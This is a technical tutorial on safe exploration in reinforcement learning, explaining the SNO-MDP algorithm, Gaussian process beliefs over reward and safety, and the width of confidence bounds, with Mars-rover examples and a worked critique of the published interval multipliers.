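# Safe exploration with Gaussian process beliefs over reward and safety

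## What does the learner have to decide, and how does it represent its beliefs?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. Safe exploration is the problem of doing this where a wrong action could wreck the agent or do lasting harm, and where nobody can list the wrong actions in advance. One family of methods uses Gaussian processes, which estimate an unknown function everywhere from a few measurements and put error bars on the estimate. The agent keeps one estimate for reward and another for safety, and it uses the optimistic end of the error bars for reward and the pessimistic end for safety. The central example is SNO-MDP, an algorithm that Wachi and Sui (2020) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

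The usual test case is a Mars rover, which dates back to Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). At the end of each Martian day, a real rover sends panoramic pictures to Earth, where operators pick out science targets and hazards and plan the next drive, typically less than 100 metres (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, 2018). A rover that drove itself could cover more ground, but it would have to identify targets and hazards alone, since the signal delay (16.6 minutes, in Moldovan and Abbeel's figures) is long enough for it to travel about 20 metres before new instructions arrive. It may carry a rough height map made from orbit, but the scientific value and exact slope of the ground ahead are unknown.

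### The decision problem

Wachi and Sui divide the terrain into cells and model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (here, the cell that the rover occupies), a set of actions (stay, up, down, left, right), a rule for what each action does, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the rover got there. In SNO-MDP, the rule is a function $f(s,a)$ that gives the next state with certainty. The agent knows this function from the start, so it knows that "up" always moves the rover one cell up. The only unknowns are two functions of the state, the reward $r(s)$ and the safety function $g(s)$.

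A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. To compare policies, one needs a single number for a whole future of rewards, and the standard choice is the value function

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s_t) + \gamma\, r(s_{t+1}) + \gamma^2\, r(s_{t+2}) + \cdots \,\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that lies $\tau$ steps ahead by $\gamma^\tau$. (The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ makes no difference when moves are certain and $r$ is fixed, but it matters once actions have random effects.) Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, as in Wachi and Sui's Mars simulation, and that the rover sits on ground worth 1 per step. Staying there forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Ground worth 2 per step, and so 20 from arrival onwards, lies across a stretch worth almost nothing. Crossing is worthwhile if it takes six steps, since $0.9^6 \times 20 \approx 10.6$, but not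 if it takes seven, since $0.9^7 \times 20 \approx 9.6$.

With known rewards, a computer can make this comparison for all routes at once. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V^*(s) = \max_{s'} \left[\, r(s') + \gamma V^*(s') \,\right],$$

where $s'$ ranges over the permitted next states, and standard methods solve it by starting from a guess and applying the equation until the numbers settle. (This form starts counting at the next state, which changes no decision.) The difficulty lies in the words "known" and "permitted".

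A state is safe when $g(s)$ is at or above a threshold $h$. The full problem is then

$$\text{maximise } V^{\pi}(s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(s_{t+\tau}) \ge h \ \text{ for all } \tau = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

Higher $g$ means safer, so a hazard such as steepness must enter $g$ with a minus sign. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) defined $g$ as the height of the cell the rover leaves minus the height of the cell it enters. Their cells were one metre wide and their threshold was $-\tan(25^\circ)$, or about $-0.47$ metres, so the rover may descend a half-metre step but may not climb one. They gave the rover's limit as 30 degrees and left a 5-degree margin, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel, modelling the same rover, had allowed only 5 degrees of climb. The designer chooses the threshold $h$, so a guarantee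 that $g$ stays above $h$ is useful only if $h$ is chosen well.

The function $g$ takes a single state as input, but a height difference depends on a move between two cells. Turchetta and colleagues therefore add an intermediate state for each action, so that the rover passes through a state such as "going up from here" before reaching the next cell. The same algorithm then runs without modification.

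### A limit at every step, or a budget overall

The constraint above binds at every step, and that includes the steps taken while learning. A good deal of safe reinforcement learning uses something looser. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe as one of the most popular formulations a budget on expected total cost. Each state and action carries a cost $c$, and the policy must satisfy

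$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i} \gamma_c^{\,i}\, c(s_i, a_i)\right] \le \xi,$$

where $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs and $\xi$ is the budget. Take a policy that wrecks the rover on one run in a hundred, and let a wreck cost 1 and everything else cost nothing. Its expected cost is at most 0.01, so a budget of 0.05 admits it with room to spare. The constraint on each state rules it out.

Methods for the two kinds of constraint also tend to differ in when they guarantee safety. Among the expected-budget methods that learn by acting in the environment, the survey lists only DOPE as having a safety guarantee during training. It lists eight methods for a fixed limit at every step, and seven of them have that guarantee. SNO-MDP is the only one of the eight listed as also guaranteeing near-optimal reward. The stricter constraint usually reduces reward somewhat, and *Safe Exploration in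 Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates it with extremely safety-critical uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare.

A suitably chosen budget can still enforce something close to the stricter demand. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a run of $T+1$ steps that must avoid all unsafe states with probability at least $1-\delta$. It assigns $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$, and the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that expected number. However, a policy can meet the probability limit and still exceed the budget. If a policy enters unsafe states with probability 0.05 and then spends ten steps in them, it meets a 5 per cent limit on the probability of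 failure, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, ten times the budget.

SNO-MDP guarantees safety with high probability, not with certainty. When moves are deterministic and $g$ is fixed, the small failure probability is the chance that the agent's error bars do not contain the true safety function. If they do contain it, no step is unsafe, so the failure probability is not a budget for accidents.

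### Three demands on every step

Wachi, Sui and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off for the agent. It has to explore the safety function, because it can only enter cells it is confident are safe. It has to explore the reward function, because other cells may have higher rewards than the best it has seen so far. And it has to use what it has already found, because discounting reduces the value of later rewards. One move can serve several of these goals, since visiting a cell gives a reading of both functions, but often the goals conflict. For example, the cell whose slope would tell the rover most about the terrain beyond may have no scientific value. The agent also can't choose its moves by safety alone because, as Wachi and Sui observe, the safest policy is often to stay at the current position, where it would learn nothing.

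Ordinary exploration methods handle the last two demands by giving the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Their guarantees assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so every mistake is recoverable. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated 15,000 steps of exploration on a 2-by-1-kilometre patch of Mars and scored each explorer by how much it reduced the entropy (roughly, the total uncertainty) of its height map. The unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater and reduced entropy by 3,214. An explorer that had to keep a 98 per cent chance of getting home when recalled reduced it by 7,680, and one with a 70 per cent requirement reduced it by 35,975. These results come from one patch of terrain, but the direction makes sense because a rover stuck in a crater can't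 explore much. Some caution helps even if information is the only goal, but beyond some point more caution reduces the information gained.

Moldovan and Abbeel also argued that safety is a property of policies rather than states. In their counterexample, two policies take the same action in the same state, but one has an 80 per cent chance of getting home and the other is certain to end in a trap, so no single label for that state could be right for both. The objection has less force when transitions are deterministic and known, because the agent can check for a route back before it enters a cell and exclude any cell that lacks one. SNO-MDP and its predecessors build their safe sets this way.

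### What the agent must have before it starts

Turchetta and colleagues call the task "hopeless" unless the agent starts in a safe location. Before the first measurement, any cell might lie below the threshold, including the one the agent occupies, so the agent has no basis for judging any action safe, even staying put. The methods therefore assume a safe seed $S_0$, a set of states known to be safe in advance. A single state is enough if some action leads from it back to itself. If the seed contains several states, the agent must be able to travel between any two of them without leaving the seed. For a rover, the landing site is the natural candidate.

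Besides the seed, the methods assume that similar states have similar safety. Without this assumption, $g$ could jump arbitrarily from one cell to the next, so a reading at one cell would carry no information about its neighbour, and the agent could never justify a first step outward from the seed. Wachi, Sui and colleagues give the example of a rover that slips badly at one spot and will probably slip in much the same way a metre further on. In a footnote, they exclude hazards that are either present or absent, such as rocks and cliffs. That is a large exclusion for a rover, and the smoothness assumption deserves more suspicion than the seed does.

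An agent can learn about a state before entering it by measuring it from a distance, even without assuming smoothness. In Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars model, the heights of different cells are statistically independent, and the rover measures them remotely, with an error that grows with distance. If an agent could learn about a cell only by driving into it, it would have to either take a blind risk or stay where it started.

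### Gaussian process beliefs

A Gaussian process (GP) makes the smoothness assumption precise enough to calculate with. It is a probability distribution over whole functions: for any finite set of states, the function's values at those states have a joint Gaussian distribution. Two ingredients fix it completely. The mean function gives the expected value at each state before any data, and by convention it is usually zero. The kernel $k(s,s')$ gives the covariance between the values at two states, which is to say how strongly they are related. *Regression*, the second chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), uses the squared exponential kernel as its running example:

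$$k(s,s') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|s-s'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance, the uncertainty about each value before any measurement. The length-scale $\ell$ is, informally, how far one has to move before the function can change much. (Many papers, Wachi and Sui's among them, call this the radial basis function kernel.)

Now suppose that the agent has taken $t$ readings $\mathbf{y}_t$ at states $s_1, \ldots, s_t$, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The updated distribution is again a GP, and its mean and variance at any state $s$ are

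$$\mu_t(s) = \mathbf{k}_t(s)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(s) = k(s,s) - \mathbf{k}_t(s)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(s).$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}_t(s)$ lists the kernel values between $s$ and each measured state, $\mathbf{K}_t$ is the matrix of kernel values among the measured states, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The first formula makes the estimate a weighted sum of the readings, usually with most of the weight on readings from closely related states. The second starts from the prior variance and subtracts the variance explained by the readings. It does not contain the readings $\mathbf{y}_t$, so an agent can calculate how much a measurement would shrink its uncertainty before taking it.

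SNO-MDP uses two of these models, one for $r$ and one for $g$, each with its own kernel and noise level. The agent's belief about each function consists of the posterior mean and standard deviation, written $b^r = (\mu^r, \sigma^r)$ for reward and $b^g = (\mu^g, \sigma^g)$ for safety. Separate kernels make sense because the two quantities can vary over quite different distances. In the Mars simulation, Wachi and Sui gave the terrain a length-scale of 15 metres and the artificially generated reward a length-scale of 2. The terrain model was a GP over heights, which also gives a GP over slopes because slopes depend linearly on heights. The drawback of using two independent models is that observations of one function can't inform the other. If interesting minerals tended to crop out on steep ground, a slope reading would be evidence about reward, but it would not change the agent's belief about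 reward.

### One reading in a corridor

For example, suppose an agent stands at cell 0 in a corridor of cells one unit apart. Its prior for safety has variance 1 and a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 2, the same settings Wachi and Sui used in their synthetic test. The agent takes a single safety reading of 1.0, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1.

With one reading, the matrix algebra reduces to ordinary arithmetic. The kernel between cell 0 and a cell at distance $d$ is $\exp(-d^2/8)$, and $\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma^2\mathbf{I}$ is $1 + 0.01 = 1.01$. For cell 1, the kernel value is 0.882, so the mean is $0.882/1.01 \approx 0.87$. The variance is $1 - 0.882^2/1.01 \approx 0.23$, so the standard deviation is 0.48.

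| Cell | Kernel value with cell 0 | Posterior mean of $g$ | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

At cell 0 the mean is nearly equal to the reading, pulled very slightly towards the prior mean of zero. Further out, the mean returns towards zero and the uncertainty rises towards its starting value, until by cell 5 the reading has almost no effect. A reading of $-1.0$ would have flipped the sign of every mean and left the last column unchanged.

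These figures depend heavily on the length-scale. Halving it to 1 gives cell 1 the figures that the table lists for cell 2. Doubling it to 4 gives cell 2 the figures for cell 1, so the same reading now supports a fairly confident claim about ground two cells away. That extra confidence comes from the kernel, not the reading. If the real terrain is rougher than the kernel implies, the error bars are too narrow in the places the agent has not yet visited.

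Even with the right kernel, the agent still needs a rule for turning a mean and a standard deviation into a decision. If the threshold were 0, cell 1 would pass if the agent subtracted one standard deviation from its estimate, leaving about 0.40, but fail if it subtracted two, leaving about $-0.08$.

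## How wide must the confidence bounds be?

The confidence multiplier, written $\beta$ for safety and $\alpha$ for reward, is the half-width of the error bars in posterior standard deviations. The usual value of 1.96 gives 95 per cent coverage for one state at one step. An exploring agent checks its error bars at hundreds of states after every reading, and a single mistake can wreck it. It therefore needs a multiplier large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function stays inside the error bars at every state and every step.

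Wachi and Sui use a confidence bound from *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017). A bandit is a decision problem without movement, in which the learner picks any point each round and receives a noisy payoff. The bound also applies to an MDP because it holds however the learner chooses its measurement points.

### What the noise may look like

Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error in the $t$-th reading. The noise is conditionally sub-Gaussian with scale $R$ if, for every real number $\theta$,

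$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta \varepsilon_t} \mid \text{past}\right] \le e^{\theta^2 R^2/2}.$$

The "past" here covers all earlier points and errors, plus the choice of the $t$-th point. The left side, as a function of $\theta$, is the moment generating function of the noise. It weights large errors exponentially, so bounding it also bounds the tails of the noise. An error of $c$ or more has probability at most $e^{-c^2/2R^2}$, or about 1.1 per cent when $c = 3R$. For Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $R$, the two sides are equal. Zero-mean noise confined to $[-R, R]$ also satisfies the inequality. For instance, if a sensor errs by $+R$ or $-R$ with equal probability, the left side is $\cosh(\theta R)$, which never exceeds the right side.

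The condition requires the noise to have zero mean given the past, but the noise need not be Gaussian, independent or equally large everywhere. A tilted slope sensor that reads 0.1 too high at every cell violates the zero-mean requirement. No multiplier from the theorem corrects for this bias, because further readings only shrink the error bars around the wrong value.

### How rough the function may be

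Every kernel has an associated space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The space consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps, $g(s) = \sum_i a_i k(s_i, s)$, together with their limits. The RKHS norm of such a sum is

$$\|g\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, k(s_i, s_j)}.$$

Chowdhury and Gopalan assume a known bound $B$ on this norm. It limits how fast the function can change:

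$$|g(s) - g(s')| \le B\sqrt{k(s,s) + k(s',s') - 2k(s,s')}.$$

In the corridor, with prior variance 1 and length-scale 2, the square root is 0.48 for neighbouring cells. If $B = 1$, safety can therefore change by at most 0.48 from one cell to the next. A function that equals 1 at both cells can have a norm as low as 1.03, but a function that drops from 1 to $-1$ between them needs a norm of at least 4.1. The designer has to choose $B$, and that choice determines how steep a drop in safety is ruled out. The problem of an unknown $B$ comes up later, as does heavier-tailed noise.

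### Two meanings of 95 per cent

The GP formulas suggest a simpler route to a multiplier, which Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, worked out alongside a harder one. On the Bayesian reading, the unknown function really is a random draw from the GP, and the noise is Gaussian with known variance. The posterior at each state is then exactly right. A Gaussian variable lies more than $c$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $e^{-c^2/2}$. Adding up these probabilities over all $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, and allotting step $t$ a share $6/(\pi^2 t^2)$ of the total failure probability (the shares sum to 1), gives the multiplier

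$$\sqrt{2\ln\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,\pi^2 t^2}{6\delta}}.$$

On a 20-by-20 grid at step 100, with $\delta = 0.05$, this is 6.1.

The frequentist reading treats the function as fixed, with norm at most $B$, and only the noise as random. The GP is then "only an aid to algorithm design", as Chowdhury and Gopalan put it. For a rover, a Bayesian guarantee of 95 per cent is an average over terrains, so the rover could still be certain to fail on one terrain in twenty. The frequentist guarantee holds for every terrain within the norm bound.

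The frequentist guarantee does not imply the Bayesian one. Srinivas and colleagues point out that, on a continuous domain, a function drawn from a GP has infinite RKHS norm with probability one, because such draws are rougher than the posterior means that can be used to build the space. On a finite grid the norm is finite but large. The squared norm of a draw equals, on average, the number of cells, so on 400 cells a typical draw has a norm of about 20. A frequentist bound that covered this draw would need a multiplier above 20, compared with 6.1 for the Bayesian bound. SNO-MDP's guarantees are frequentist and assume one norm bound on $r$ and another on $g$.

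### How much the readings can reveal

The frequentist multiplier does not count states. In place of their number it uses the information gain. For readings at a set $A$ of points, this is the mutual information between the readings and the function under the GP model, which works out as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\left(\mathbf{I} + \lambda^{-1}\mathbf{K}_A\right),$$

where $\mathbf{K}_A$ is the kernel matrix of the points and $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the model assumes. $\Gamma_t$ is the largest value that any $t$ points can achieve. The same quantity is a sum with one term per reading, $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1 + \sigma_{i-1}^2(s_i)/\lambda)$ for the $i$-th, so a reading contributes little if the agent could already predict it.

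In the corridor example with $\lambda = 1$, the first reading contributes 0.35 to the gain. A second reading adds 0.20 at the same cell, 0.24 at the neighbouring cell, or 0.35 far away. Fourteen readings at unrelated places would give a gain of roughly 5.

Finding the best $t$ points exactly is NP-hard, but Srinivas and colleagues show that repeatedly picking the point with the largest posterior standard deviation achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63 per cent, of the maximum information gain $\Gamma_t$. Dividing the information gain from these points by 0.63 therefore gives an upper bound on $\Gamma_t$. Posterior standard deviations do not depend on the readings, so a designer can compute this bound before the rover moves. How fast $\Gamma_t$ grows with $t$ depends on the kernel and matters most for regret, which the next section covers.

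### The bound

Under these assumptions, Theorem 2 of Chowdhury and Gopalan establishes that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|g(s) - \mu_{t-1}(s)| \le \beta_t\, \sigma_{t-1}(s) \quad \text{for all states } s \text{ and all steps } t,$$

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\Gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}.$$

The two terms correspond to two sources of error. Even with perfectly accurate readings, the posterior mean would differ from $g$, because the GP formula pulls it towards zero and has to interpolate between measured states. This part of the error is at most $B\sigma_{t-1}(s)$. The rest comes from noise. For $\lambda = 1$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by $\sigma_{t-1}(s)$ times the square root of a single number that does not depend on $s$, so controlling that number controls the error at all states at once. After $t$ readings, with errors collected in a vector $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$,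 the number satisfies

$$\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t^\top \mathbf{K}_t(\mathbf{K}_t + \mathbf{I})^{-1}\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t \;\le\; 2R^2 \ln\frac{\sqrt{\det(\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{K}_t)}}{\delta}.$$

This inequality is self-normalised because it bounds the accumulated noise relative to a matrix built from the same measurement points. The information gain enters through the determinant on the right, since half the logarithm of that determinant is at most $\Gamma_t$. An agent could also use the determinant for the points it has visited, which gives a narrower interval than the worst case over all possible points.

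### Why it holds at every step at once

The simplest case is an agent that measures one state over and over. With prior variance 1, the inequality reduces to a statement about the running sum of errors $E_t = \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$:

$$|E_t| \le R\sqrt{2(1+t)\ln\frac{\sqrt{1+t}}{\delta}} \quad \text{for all } t.$$

A fixed multiple of $R\sqrt{t}$ cannot bound the sum of the errors at every $t$. If the errors are independent Gaussians and someone checks after every reading whether their sum is within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, it will eventually exceed that limit with probability 1. The bound therefore has to grow slightly faster than $\sqrt{t}$. At $t = 100$ with $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 32.7, compared with 19.6 for a single check at a time fixed in advance.

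The proof constructs a quantity that behaves like a gambler's fortune. For any number $\theta$, let

$$M_t = \exp\left(\theta E_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 R^2 t\right).$$

The process starts at 1, and the sub-Gaussian condition ensures that its expected next value never exceeds its current value. This makes it a supermartingale, like the money of a gambler who plays fair or unfavourable games. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. This guarantee covers all steps at once, including a step that the agent picks after looking at its data. Chowdhury and Gopalan reach the same conclusion by examining the first step where the bound fails.

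Each value of $\theta$ gives a tight bound only near one value of $t$, so the proof averages $M_t$ over a Gaussian distribution of $\theta$. The average is still a supermartingale and has the closed form $(1+t)^{-1/2}\exp\left(E_t^2/(2R^2(1+t))\right)$. Requiring this to stay below $1/\delta$ and solving for $E_t$ gives the bound. For readings at many states, the proof averages over random functions instead of random numbers, and $1+t$ becomes $\det(\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{K}_t)$.

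### The trouble with infinitely many dimensions

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved an inequality of this kind in 2011 for functions with $d$ unknown coefficients, where $d$ is finite. Their proof averages over a random vector with $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates. The squared exponential kernel corresponds to infinitely many coefficients, and a vector with infinitely many independent coordinates of equal variance has infinite length, so it lies outside the space. Chowdhury and Gopalan attribute the obstacle to the normalising matrix, which gains a row with every reading, and to the random stopping time, which rules out a mixture tailored to a particular $t$.

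The proof avoids this problem with a "double mixture". It averages over functions drawn from the GP, of which only the values at measured states matter, and over an independent sequence of Gaussian numbers with small variance $\eta$. The second average is needed because $\mathbf{K}_t$ cannot be inverted when a state is visited more than once. It also explains two odd features of the theorem: the posterior uses $\lambda = 1 + \eta$ with $\eta = 2/T$, where $T$ is the planned number of rounds, and the extra $\eta$ adds at most 1 inside the bracket of $\beta_t$.

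The finite-dimensional proof turns out to need less repair than this suggests. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, keep only the first $N$ coordinates, apply the finite-dimensional result to those, and let $N$ go to infinity. The determinant converges, and no term in the bound depends on $N$. They also point out that Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 thesis already contained an essentially equivalent result, which later work on kernels had largely overlooked. In units of posterior standard deviations, their version gives

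$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\left(\Gamma_{t-1} + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}$$

for any fixed $\lambda > 0$, with $\Gamma$ and the posterior computed at the same $\lambda$. The 1 has gone. The $\sqrt{\Gamma}$ has to stay, at least in general: Whitehouse and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Lattimore that inequalities of this type cannot have a better dependence on information gain.

### What the formulas give in numbers

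For a fixed function, Srinivas and colleagues had obtained a far larger multiplier. Their $\beta_t$ is the square of the multiplier, and their $B$ bounds the squared norm. If $B$ instead bounds the norm itself, their multiplier is $\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\Gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)}$. Their result also requires bounded noise. The table uses $B = 1$, $R = 1$, $\lambda = 1$, $\Gamma = 5$, $t = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$. It ignores the tiny $2/T$ in Chowdhury and Gopalan's $\lambda$ and the small difference between $\Gamma_t$ and $\Gamma_{t-1}$.

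| Source | Multiplier | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | $\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\Gamma\ln^3(t/\delta)}$ | 812 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | $B + R\sqrt{2(\Gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}$ | 5.2 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | $B + (R/\sqrt{\lambda})\sqrt{2(\Gamma + \ln(1/\delta))}$ | 5.0 |

A multiplier of 812 is too large to be useful to an agent. Suppose the safety threshold is 0, a state's true safety value is 1, and the agent measures that state repeatedly with noise of standard deviation 1. With a multiplier of 5.2, the agent can certify the state as safe after about 30 measurements. With 812, it needs about 660,000, even if the multiplier stops growing. The constant 300 and the cubed logarithm come from the method of proof, so we can infer little from the large multiplier about the agent's actual uncertainty.

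Practitioners have mostly gone below even the smaller values. Srinivas and colleagues found by cross-validation that their algorithm worked better on synthetic functions when they divided their Bayesian $\beta_t$ by 5, which would reduce the 6.1 in the earlier example to 2.7. Error bars that are too narrow lose some payoff in their problem, but in safe exploration they can lead to the loss of the rover. Wachi and Sui nevertheless used constants of the same order in their synthetic test, 2 for safety and 3 for reward at every step.

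### A square root in SNO-MDP

It is unclear whether the standard deviation should be multiplied by those constants or by their square roots. Wachi and Sui define $\beta_t$ with Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula, but their safety interval has half-width $\beta_t^{1/2}\sigma_{t-1}(s)$. Their lemma for reward uses $\alpha_t^{1/2}$ in the same place. They derive both lemmas from Theorem 2 of Chowdhury and Gopalan, which multiplies the standard deviation by $\beta_t$ itself. In the example above, the square root reduces the multiplier from 5.2 to 2.3, so the intervals are less than half as wide as the cited theorem supports. The square root narrows the interval whenever the theorem's multiplier exceeds 1, which it always does if $B$ is at least 1.

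A difference in the assumptions makes up for this only when the norm and the noise are very small. Wachi and Sui let $B$ bound the squared norm, so the norm itself is at most $\sqrt{B}$. If $N$ is the noise term, the theorem then requires $\sqrt{B} + N$, but the lemma gives $\sqrt{B + N}$. Squaring both shows that the lemma's version is large enough only if $2\sqrt{B} + N \le 1$. The most likely explanation is that Wachi and Sui mixed two conventions, since Srinivas and colleagues also bound the squared norm and the noise, and their multiplier is the square root of their $\beta_t$. The pseudocode for SNO-MDP also multiplies the reward's standard deviation by $\alpha$, while the accompanying text uses $\sqrt{\alpha}$.

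In the corridor, with the threshold at 0, whether the agent may move depends on what a setting of 2 means. If it means two standard deviations, the lower bound at cell 1 is $-0.08$ and the cell fails. If it means $\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations, the lower bound is 0.20 and the cell passes.

Removing the root is not quite enough when the sensor is precise. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem computes the posterior with $\lambda$ just above 1 regardless of the actual noise, whereas Wachi and Sui use the actual noise variance. With $\lambda = R^2$, the factor $R/\sqrt{\lambda}$ in the version by Whitehouse and colleagues equals 1, however small $R$ is. Take $R = 0.1$, and suppose that $\Gamma$ is still 5 at the new $\lambda$. The multiplier should then be 5.0. The formula in SNO-MDP gives 1.4 without the extra root and 1.2 with it. (The same mismatch appears in Chowdhury and Gopalan's own synthetic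 experiments, which set $\lambda = R^2$.)

So the safety guarantee does not follow from the cited theorem for the intervals as published. A simple fix is to use the multiplier directly and compute everything at the same $\lambda$. However, the wider intervals certify fewer states from the same readings, and $\beta^2$ replaces $\beta$ in the number of samples that the proofs require. This does not imply that the agent was unsafe in the experiments, where the constants were set by hand and the theoretical intervals are already conservative.

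### When the noise is usually small

All these multipliers depend on $R$, which for bounded noise is usually the largest possible error. A slope sensor might never be off by more than 1, while its error has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Two inequalities from 2025 take advantage of this by using the variance of the noise.

*Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (Metelli, Drago and Mussi, 2025) is designed for payoffs whose variance changes from point to point, such as yes-or-no outcomes. Its inequality weights each measurement point by its own noise variance, and the maximum error $R$ appears only in a secondary term. The inequality holds at all steps and in infinitely many dimensions. But its leading term includes a factor of $\sqrt{73}$, about 8.5, so it is better suited to proving rates than to setting a rover's safety margin.

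The constants are much smaller in Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas (2025), in *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*. For a run of fixed length, with errors of at most $R$ and variance at most $\sigma^2$, one of their results bounds the noise term at $\lambda = 1$ by

$$\frac{C^2}{R}\, h^{-1}\!\left(\frac{R^2}{C^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right), \qquad h(u) = (1+u)\ln(1+u) - u,$$

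where one can take $C^2 = 4\Gamma\sigma^2$ (here $h$ is a function, not the safety threshold). With the same figures as in the table and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the full multiplier including $B$ is 3.2, compared with 5.2 from the older formula. If the standard deviation is 1, as large as $R$ allows, it is 14.3. Martinez-Taboada and colleagues themselves note that the sub-Gaussian bound is sharper when $R$ is close to the true standard deviation. In this example the two break even when the standard deviation is about a quarter of $R$.

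A rover team would seldom know the variance in advance, so Martinez-Taboada and colleagues also give a version that estimates it from the data. This version requires the variance to be the same everywhere. It stays valid for a run of any length, but the interval is wider by a logarithmic factor. Better noise inequalities can shrink only the second term of the multiplier, so even with a perfect sensor the multiplier would still be $B$.

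## How does an upper confidence bonus balance exploration and reward?

Even with valid error bars, the agent needs a rule for deciding when to visit an uncertain state. If we assume for now that every state is safe, the agent only has to decide how much reward to give up in order to learn. Finding the exact answer takes far too much computation, so the agent can use the upper confidence bonus as a substitute that takes little.

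### Planning with beliefs

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is in a cell that gives a reward of 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10. The next cell gives either 2 per step or nothing, and one visit reveals which. The agent assigns probability $p$ to the good case. If it plans as though its estimate will never change, it values the new cell at $20p$ and moves only if $p$ exceeds 0.5. But if it finds nothing there, it can go back, having lost one step. With that option, trying the cell is worth $20p + 9(1-p)$, which exceeds 10 whenever $p$ is above 1/11. The value of information explains the gap between 0.5 and 1/11. That value depends on how much the future counts. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent should try the cell only if $p$ is above 1/3.

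A planner can account for information exactly by treating its belief as part of the state, alongside its position. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces this construction, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, to Duff's work in 2002. When moves are known and only the reward is uncertain, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_{s'} \left[\, \mu_b(s') + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_y\, V^*(s', b') \,\right].$$

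Here $\mu_b(s')$ is the estimated reward at the next state, $y$ is the reading the agent might get there, and $b'$ is the belief it would hold after that reading. The solution is Bayes-optimal, which means no other policy collects more reward on average over the problems the prior allows.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the version with random moves and calls it computationally intractable. According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), this is because the enlarged state space is continuous or unbounded, and because predicting the next belief requires an integral over everything the agent considers possible. For a GP the integral is easy, because the next reading has a Gaussian distribution, but there are still too many beliefs to enumerate. With five actions and readings rounded to ten values, there are $50^{10}$, or about $10^{17}$, possible histories ten steps ahead. Sampling some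 of these futures gives an approximation, as in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), but the agent must run a large search before every move.

### A bonus in place of the calculation

A much less computationally demanding approach is to hold the belief fixed while planning and rate unfamiliar states above their estimates. R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2002, is a crude version of this. In each state, it assigns the largest possible reward to every action the agent has tried fewer than a set number of times, and plans as if those rewards were real. The agent either earns a near-optimal reward or reaches something unfamiliar and learns from it.

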